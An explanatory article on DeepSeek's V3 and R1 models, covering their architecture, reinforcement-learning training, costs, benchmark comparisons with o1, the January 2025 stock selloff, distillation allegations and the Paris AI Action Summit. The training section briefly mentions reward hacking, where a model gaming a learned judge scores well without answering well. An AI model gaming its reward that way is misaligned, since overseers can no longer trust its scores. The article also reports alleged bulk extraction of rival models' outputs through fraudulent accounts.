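# DeepSeek's January 2025 releases and the AI race argument at the Paris summit

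## What did DeepSeek release, and what was the Paris summit?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company based in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free. DeepSeek said R1 performed as well as o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. On 10 and 11 February, political leaders, executives and researchers from more than 100 countries met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international meetings on AI. The DeepSeek shock, meaning the market, press and political reaction to R1, came in the weeks between. By the time the summit began, many people in politics and business thought R1 showed that China was catching up with the United States. Some also concluded that regulating AI had become too risky for Western governments.

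### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its subject was frontier safety, which means work on severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as people losing control of them. *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries and that the closing declaration had 29 signatories.

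South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit continued the safety work, mainly through voluntary commitments by AI companies on how they would handle severe risks from their own frontier models. The leaders' declaration had only 11 signatories, including the European Union.

France hosted the third summit, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to promote the use of AI and attract investment, and the organisers put "action" in the title where the British had put "safety". They also widened the subject to include culture, jobs, the environment and access for poorer countries. More than 1,000 people took part, including several dozen heads of state. CSIS points out that a crowd of that size made agreement harder to reach but suited a host looking for investors.

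### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. According to IBM's *DeepSeek*, three computer scientists founded the fund in 2016. The programmer Simon Willison calls the lab an arm of the fund. Between Christmas 2024 and late January 2025, DeepSeek released a general model called V3, a chatbot app and the R1 model. Press coverage often failed to distinguish between the three.

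DeepSeek released V3 first, posting the files on 25 December 2024 before it had published any description of them. Willison wrote in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that the release looked "very significant". He noted that the model had 685 billion parameters, in 688 gigabytes of files, while the largest model Meta had released had 405 billion. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that make up a model and that training adjusts. A developer who already had access ran V3 through a coding test, where it scored 48.4% and came second to o1. Specialists therefore had good reason to take DeepSeek seriously a month before the stock market did.

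V3 and R1 both have open weights: DeepSeek published the trained parameters, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. Neither the company nor a government can take back copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek calls the models "fully open-source", which slightly overstates their openness because it did not publish the training data.

The app followed in January. In a notice of 15 January, DeepSeek (2025) described it as free, without advertisements or in-app purchases, and "powered by world-class DeepSeek-V3". DeepSeek had not yet released R1 to the public, though the app already had a button for a "Deep-Think" mode.

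R1 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. The steps help most with mathematics, programming and other problems where an early mistake ruins the result. OpenAI had made the approach famous with o1 in the autumn of 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own version that November, and *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that it performed about as well as the preview of o1 on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. Unlike o1, DeepSeek's preview let users read the steps. Users could send it 50 messages a day, and DeepSeek promised an open release but gave no date.

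DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, publishing the model's weights with a technical report. DeepSeek (2025) announced "performance on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, code and reasoning. The model came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it commercially, modify it, or train other models on its answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Developers could instead rent R1 over the internet for $2.19 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. DeepSeek had built R1 on top of V3, at a cost that soon became famous and disputed.

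### The market fall of 27 January

Not much happened on the stock market for a week. Then on Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app became the top free app on Apple's US App Store, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025) noted that the app's description still listed V3 as the model behind it.

On the same day, investors sold technology shares around the world. Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use to train and run their models, fell just under 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street at the time, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Edge Singapore gave $589 billion, and other outlets rounded to $600 billion. On any of these figures, the loss was more than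 double the previous record of about $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

Other companies' shares fell too. The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 3.1%. NBC DFW reported that the chipmaker Broadcom lost 17% of its value, or $200 billion, and that the software and data-centre company Oracle lost 14%. Only six days earlier, Oracle had appeared as a main investor in Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centres in the United States.

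Investors feared that good models might need far fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. Nvidia was especially exposed to a change of mood because its shares had risen 239% in 2023 and another 171% in 2024. The size of the fall therefore reflects how much future chip spending investors had built into the price, much more than how Chinese models compared with American ones. Reuters tied the selloff to a free AI assistant that DeepSeek had launched "last week", but that date fits R1 rather than the app, which was already twelve days old.

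Since October 2022, US export controls have limited which advanced chips companies may sell to China. Washington meant them to hold back Chinese AI, so many people saw a strong Chinese model as a sign that the controls had failed.

### Timeline, December 2024 to February 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2024 | DeepSeek posts the weights of V3. |
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek announces its free chatbot app, running on V3. |
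| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. Donald Trump takes office as US president. |
| 21 January | Trump and company executives announce Stargate. |
| 27 January | The app tops Apple's US list of free apps. Nvidia loses about $590 billion in market value. |
| 29 January | A panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publishes the first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after Bletchley Park. |
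| 7 February | EU officials circulate the text of the summit statement to member states. |
| 10–11 February | The AI Action Summit meets in Paris. On the second day about 60 signatories endorse the statement; the United States and the United Kingdom do not. |
| 14 February | The British government renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. |

The order of events makes it hard to trace effects back to R1. A new American administration took office on the day DeepSeek published the model, so the election alone could explain a difference between American policy in December and in February. The safety report came out two days after the crash, when DeepSeek dominated the news, but it had been in preparation since the first summit.

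### Who signed, and how many

The summit's main document was the Paris statement, which the AI Action Summit (2025) published under the title *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It is a few pages long and covers only civil uses of AI. The signatories called for wider access to AI, for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", for attention to its effects on jobs and energy use, and for more international cooperation. They praised the safety work of the Bletchley Park and Seoul meetings and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new ones on frontier models. The wording predated the two-day summit. On 7 February, the Council of the European Union (2025) sent national delegations a text "to be adopted" in Paris.

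China, India, Japan, Canada and every member state of the European Union signed the summit's statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for what CSIS describes as very different reasons.

Published counts of the summit declaration's signatories range from 58 to 63, partly because of a clerical error. The French presidency's first list has 58 numbered entries for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names only 57. It also lists fifteen other bodies, including the United Nations, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. In the French text, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the presidency removed the second Estonia and added Cambodia, bringing the total to 58 countries. It also cut the other bodies to the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories.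 Reports of 58 countries, such as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), and reports of 60 signatories can therefore both be correct.

More signatories joined later. Reuters reported from Paris that the presidency was leaving the list open, and by 14 February TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) put the number of countries at 61. Climate Action, an organisation that runs environmental conferences, counts 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries and the two unions. CSIS also gives 61, but for "countries and regional blocs" together, which is probably the country count under a loose label. "About 60" is accurate enough for most purposes, though it somewhat overstates the breadth of support, since 27 of the countries belong to the European Union, which also signed in its own right.

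### Two claims about R1

Much of the commentary on these events described AI development as a race between nations that one side wins, and judged policy by whether it helps a country win. In this race framing, a model release in Hangzhou and a diplomatic text in Paris are part of the same contest, and any rule for AI companies handicaps the country that imposes it.

People who argued in terms of an AI race in early 2025 usually made two claims. One was that the gap between the United States and China was closing, and that R1 proved it. Evidence about models, chips and costs can support or undermine that claim. The other was that regulation would make the United States, or the West as a whole, lose its lead. Even if the gap is narrow, this second claim holds only if the rules slow American or European developers enough to change who is ahead, so a person could accept the first claim and still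 want the rules.

Whether the claims were true is a separate question from whether they influenced anyone. Ministers and officials cited DeepSeek freely in February 2025, but politicians can cite a recent event to support a policy their government chose a year earlier. It is harder to establish whether any delegation in Paris would have decided differently about what to commit to if DeepSeek had never released R1.

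## How was R1 built, and what did it cost?

DeepSeek built R1 by first training V3 and then training that model much more briefly in reasoning. By its own figures, the final training runs cost $5.576 million for V3 and another $294,000 for R1. Those sums are credible, but they cover only part of what DeepSeek spent.

DeepSeek described the work in three papers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came out with R1 in January. In September 2025, Nature published a fuller, peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

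### V3 and its experts

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A model ten times larger therefore needs about ten times the computation. DeepSeek avoided most of that cost with a mixture-of-experts design. Its engineers split the largest part of nearly every layer into many small networks, the "experts", and added a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In V3 the router picks 8 experts out of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging models of this type, while a shared expert processes every token. As a result, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one eighteenth, on any one token. (Willison's count of 685 billion also took in an extra module in the published files.)

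The router scores each expert by how well the token's internal representation matches a vector that stands for that expert. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A few experts can attract most of the tokens, leaving the chips that hold the other experts idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which tends to make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score that affects which experts are chosen but not how their outputs are weighted. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

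The design saves computation but not memory. A machine running V3 still has to hold all 671 billion parameters, because the next token may need different experts.

DeepSeek also cut costs by compressing the record that the model keeps of earlier text and by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It scheduled the work so that chips could exchange data while they were calculating. The scheduling suited the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, computes as fast as the H100 but has a slower network connection, according to *DeepSeek Debates* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's chips before the restrictions took effect, according to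 The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

The main training run took less than two months and covered 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

### R1-Zero and the checkable answer

Developers usually teach a model to reason through supervised fine-tuning, by showing it worked solutions that people have written or checked. DeepSeek first skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3, which had not been trained as a chatbot. The model attempted problems, a program scored each attempt, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues explain that they suspected human examples might keep a model from finding better methods of its own.

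The approach needs questions whose answers a program can check. The Nature supplement lists 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, and thousands more in programming and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. In mathematics, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. For code, a program ran the model's solution against test cases. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between two markers, but nothing for the quality of that reasoning. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network as the judge because a model in training often finds ways to get high scores from such a judge without answering well, which researchers call reward hacking.

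To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which some of its researchers had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case. The algorithm then gives each answer an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

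Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards.

If the model writes four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer considerably more likely and those of the wrong answers somewhat less likely. If three of the four were right, each correct answer would get only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so rare successes and rare failures have the largest effect. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard for it.

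To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an answer. It also applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The standard alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network about as large as the model itself to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In the supplement, DeepSeek compared the two methods on a much smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less computation and tuning.

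R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and a total of 512 answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to Guo and colleagues. Its answers also grew much longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly went back over its work, and late in training it began to write "wait" far more often before correcting itself, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

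The model's use of the word "wait" spiked after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which it says caused a jump in both length and accuracy. The higher limit may explain part of the change. V3's training data also included a lot of mathematics and code with worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning was probably drawing out abilities that the base model already had in some form.

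### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics and poor as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it wrote badly on general subjects. DeepSeek therefore went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions. R1-Zero had produced the drafts, software had discarded the wrong ones, and human annotators and V3 had rewritten the rest in a conversational style.
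2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the new model answer a large set of questions many times over and kept about 600,000 correct answers. To these it added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable answers with ratings for helpfulness and safety from other models. DeepSeek used those ratings only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

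R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and the supervised stages mainly made the model pleasant to use. On the AIME mathematics test, R1-Zero's score of 77.9% fell to 59.0% after the first stage, then rose to 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8% after the later ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model handles ordinary requests, the score rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1.

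### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek's claim in January 2025 that R1 performed "on par" with o1 rested on test results such as these, all in per cent:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
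| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 performed about equally well in mathematics. The AIME for a given year has 30 problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points is about a fifth of one problem. o1 often scored higher on the other tests, and much higher on factual knowledge. "On par" is therefore a fair description for mathematics and competition programming, but too generous for the models in general.

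DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. The testing conditions may therefore have differed. The test questions may also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek deleted training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but it acknowledged in the supplement that this would miss paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated. MATH-500 is one of those tests. The 2024 AIME is only a little safer, since students took it months before V3's training data ended in July 2024.

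### The cost of the final training runs

DeepSeek calculated its costs by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Training run | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
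| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The "$6 million" that became famous in January 2025 was therefore the cost of V3, which DeepSeek had published a month before R1. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* noted that DeepSeek gave no estimate for R1 until the Nature paper in September. People who said R1 cost $6 million were quoting V3's figure, but they were close to the right total, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. The $294,000 figure is more misleading on its own, because it covers only the work of turning V3 into a reasoning model. That work was still remarkable, since it doubled V3's score on AIME for about 5% more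 chip time.

### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek was open about the limits of its sum. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component to see how much it contributes.) The totals also leave out:

- staff pay
- failed and abandoned runs
- the purchase of the chips and data centres, except for the share that an hourly rent would cover
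- early experiments for R1 with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips
- the cost of running the app and serving its users.

V3's fine-tuning used outputs from an earlier model in the R1 series, and the V3 table also has no entry for training that model.

Estimates of DeepSeek's overall spending are far higher. SemiAnalysis put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them, and believed the company had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, summarising the same analysis, gives a lower server figure of about $1.3 billion and a total of about 50,000 chips from the same Nvidia generation. These are outsiders' estimates, and the gap between them suggests they are rough.

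DeepSeek shares the chips behind the $1.6 billion figure with High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading, and they will serve for many models. Some commentators were therefore wrong to call that figure the "true cost" of R1. It is what a company has to spend to be able to train a model like V3, and the $5.9 million covers only the last successful attempt.

The cost of developing V3 and R1 lies somewhere in between. The Decoder found estimates for V3 alone ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Other companies' accounts suggest a rough lower end. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, found in 2026 that final training runs made up less than half of research computing at three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek followed that pattern, its research computing cost more than $11 million, excluding salaries.

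American companies' costs look similarly low when only the final training run is counted, so a fair comparison must use the same measure for both sides. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the "tens of millions of dollars" that rival models had reportedly cost.

### What users paid

The difference was larger in the price customers paid per token. At release, DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much in each case. A 10,000-token answer, including the reasoning, cost about 2 cents from R1 and 60 cents from o1. In web notes titled *DeepSeek-R1*, Glenn Lockwood rounded the saving to 95%.

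However, a model's price can differ from what it costs to run. OpenAI could charge a large margin on o1 while it had few competitors, and DeepSeek may have accepted a small margin or none to attract users. The bill also depends on the number of tokens, and Guo and colleagues admit that R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions, which uses extra tokens. Still, anyone with suitable hardware could download R1 and offer it at their own price, so its low price did not depend only on DeepSeek's willingness to forgo profit.

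### Computation and the legal thresholds

The amount of computation used to train V3 matters because outsiders can use it to check DeepSeek's account, and because lawmakers have used computation to decide which models need special rules.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For V3 this gives:

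6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a well-run cluster. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* made the same estimate of the total, rounded to 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and judged DeepSeek's reported numbers "if anything high" for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used more detailed formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, against DeepSeek's 2.8 million. It concluded that V3 fits the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its computing needs. These calculations are evidence against the sceptics' view that DeepSeek must have hidden a much larger training run, but they cannot rule out earlier runs that DeepSeek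 did not report.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra duties on the model's developer. In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Training V3 took about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1's extra training added 5% to the chip time, so it hardly changes this comparison.

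The mixture-of-experts design kept V3 below the European threshold. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, but R1 matched o1 in mathematics without setting off either automatic trigger. Such thresholds measure the computation used to train a model, and DeepSeek had found ways to get better performance from less computation.

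### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Some American critics suspected another reason for the low cost, which was that DeepSeek had used distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The practice is common and often legitimate, and DeepSeek made its six smaller models by distilling R1. But OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek distilled US models to gain an edge*. If it had, the $5.9 million would leave out the part of R1's real cost that OpenAI had paid.

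DeepSeek's answer became public in September 2025, in documents published with the Nature paper. Its researchers had told the peer reviewers that they had not trained R1 to copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, they wrote that they had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They conceded that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained some of those models' knowledge indirectly. They said they had not included such material on purpose.

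DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm its rebuttal. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told the magazine that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories had reproduced much of the effect with reinforcement learning alone. Their results are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's outputs to make a reasoning model, though they do not prove that DeepSeek never used them.

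On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI alleged that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

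Eleven days later, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total, and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is the kind of text a developer would want for training a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers. DeepSeek's total was far smaller than MiniMax's 13 million, but R1's first training stage needed only a few thousand examples, so a small collection could still have been useful.

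OpenAI and Anthropic can see their own traffic, and their allegations are detailed. But both companies compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used the same post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. More importantly for R1, neither company showed that the activity took place before January 2025. OpenAI's memo concerned DeepSeek's efforts to train its next generation of models, and Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges.

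Others have since gone further. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited DeepSeek's description of using external data to improve the model, which does not establish that the data came from an American company. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued from the 2026 disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may well be true of later Chinese models. For R1, the public evidence shows only that V3 probably absorbed some of OpenAI's outputs from the web. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on them.

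## Did R1 show that the gap between the United States and China was closing?

In early 2025 people used "the gap" to mean at least four things: the difference in test scores between the best American and Chinese models, the number of months by which Chinese developers trailed, the difference in total computing power between the two countries, and the difference in how widely people elsewhere used each side's models. R1 was good evidence that the first two gaps had become small. It had little bearing on computing power, and in February 2025 it was too early to judge use abroad.

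### Test scores in early 2025

The most widely quoted scores come from the AI Index, an annual report from a Stanford University institute. At the end of 2023, the best American models led Chinese models by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 13.5 on MMMU, which includes questions about images (Stanford HAI, 2025). They led by 24.3 points on a set of mathematics problems and 31.6 on a programming test. In the 2025 edition, the institute judged that American models no longer had so clear an advantage.

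The report also tracked ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In January 2024 the top-rated American model was 103 points ahead of the top-rated Chinese one, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which reuses the report's data. By February 2025 the lead was 23 points (1,385 to 1,362), The Decoder reported.

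On a chess-style scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win this share of the votes:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 103 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 23 points means winning about 53%. An ordinary user in February 2025 would therefore have had trouble telling which country's best model was better. That was a real achievement for the Chinese developers, but users' votes are a poor guide to how well models handle long or specialised work.

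### How many months behind?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scored 139.3. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, scored 135.3, and the full o1, which followed in December, scored 142.3. R1 was therefore probably better than an American model released four months earlier and a little worse than one released about six weeks earlier. The comparison with o1 is uncertain because the two models' margins of error overlap.

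The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting back to the nearest weaker American model overstates the delay, while counting back to the nearest stronger one understates it. For R1, these two methods give a range of six weeks to a little over four months. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

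Epoch AI measures the gap by counting the months from a Chinese model's release back to that of an American model that was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The longest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. The shortest was four months, which corresponds to the release of R1. The measured gap jumps each time a Chinese model passes an American one, so the improvement looks more sudden than it was, but the gap had clearly narrowed.

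All these figures compare models that the public could use. DeepSeek had nearly caught up with the best American model on sale, but OpenAI already had a better one, o3. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025.

### Amodei's cost curve

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known case against alarm, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, about a week after R1's release. He accepted that DeepSeek's engineers had done impressive work but denied that they had changed the economics of AI.

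His argument starts from the observation that spending more on training produces better models in a fairly regular way. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and chips also lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance each year. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut this cost by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025, he guessed that all the improvements together were cutting it by a factor of about four a year.

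Amodei applied this to V3 by comparing it with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. If costs fell fourfold each year, an equally good model should now cost a quarter to a third as much. But V3 was worse than Sonnet, especially at practical programming. Amodei put the shortfall at a factor of two, meaning that a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet to train at the time. Combining the fourfold fall with this factor of two, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year before and still have been on trend.

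If "a few" tens of millions means $30 million to $50 million, V3, at its published cost of $5.6 million, was between five and nine times cheaper, which is close to the expected saving. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had produced a model near the level of American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money. He found it new, and "geopolitically significant", that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

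He thought R1 less interesting than V3. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on it brought huge gains. Therefore, for a short time, several companies with a good base model could match o1. He expected this to end once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this training.

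Nearly all the numbers in the calculation are Amodei's own estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. By his account, V3 came 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. Over that period, a fourfold annual fall cuts costs by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2, not three to four. Doubling this for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3, which would put V3 either on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. With the older rate of 1.68 a year, V3 would be far ahead. The faster rate seems more realistic, since Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any other transformative technology. However, that research concerned prices rather than training costs, and Amodei had a commercial interest in the answer.

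Even if all of Amodei's figures are right, DeepSeek had become about as efficient as the leading American laboratories, since they had set the trend it was on. This counts against the view that American companies were years ahead in know-how. Amodei also left out R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason without worked examples. DeepSeek had published the method, which made it easier for other Chinese companies to follow.

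His argument works well against the popular belief that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, but it gives much less reason to think that the gap in engineering skill was still wide.

### Did the export controls fail?

DeepSeek received the H800 chips it used for V3 before Washington banned their sale to China in October 2023. The original controls had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H100 but allowed the comparable H800, so V3 is evidence that those controls had a large loophole. It could not show whether the stricter rules would work, because DeepSeek's chips predated them.

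Less is known about the company's other chips. Amodei relied on SemiAnalysis's figure of about 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s in total. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China in January 2025. Any H100s must have been smuggled, since the controls had covered them from the start. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant".

Those who thought R1 proved that the controls had failed could point out that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI in mathematics more than two years after the controls began. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) still described the achievement as showing that Chinese companies could compete with Silicon Valley despite the restrictions.

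Amodei, by contrast, argued that the export controls were never going to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He said a country could hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He expected the most capable models of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, and at that scale strict controls could determine whether China had such models at all. He also took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were having an effect, since a company with free choice would have bought only H100s.

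But Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, and that the export controls were not the main reason for its innovations. If so, R1 can't be evidence that the controls were already slowing DeepSeek down. His case for the controls was a forecast about a later period, which R1 did not test.

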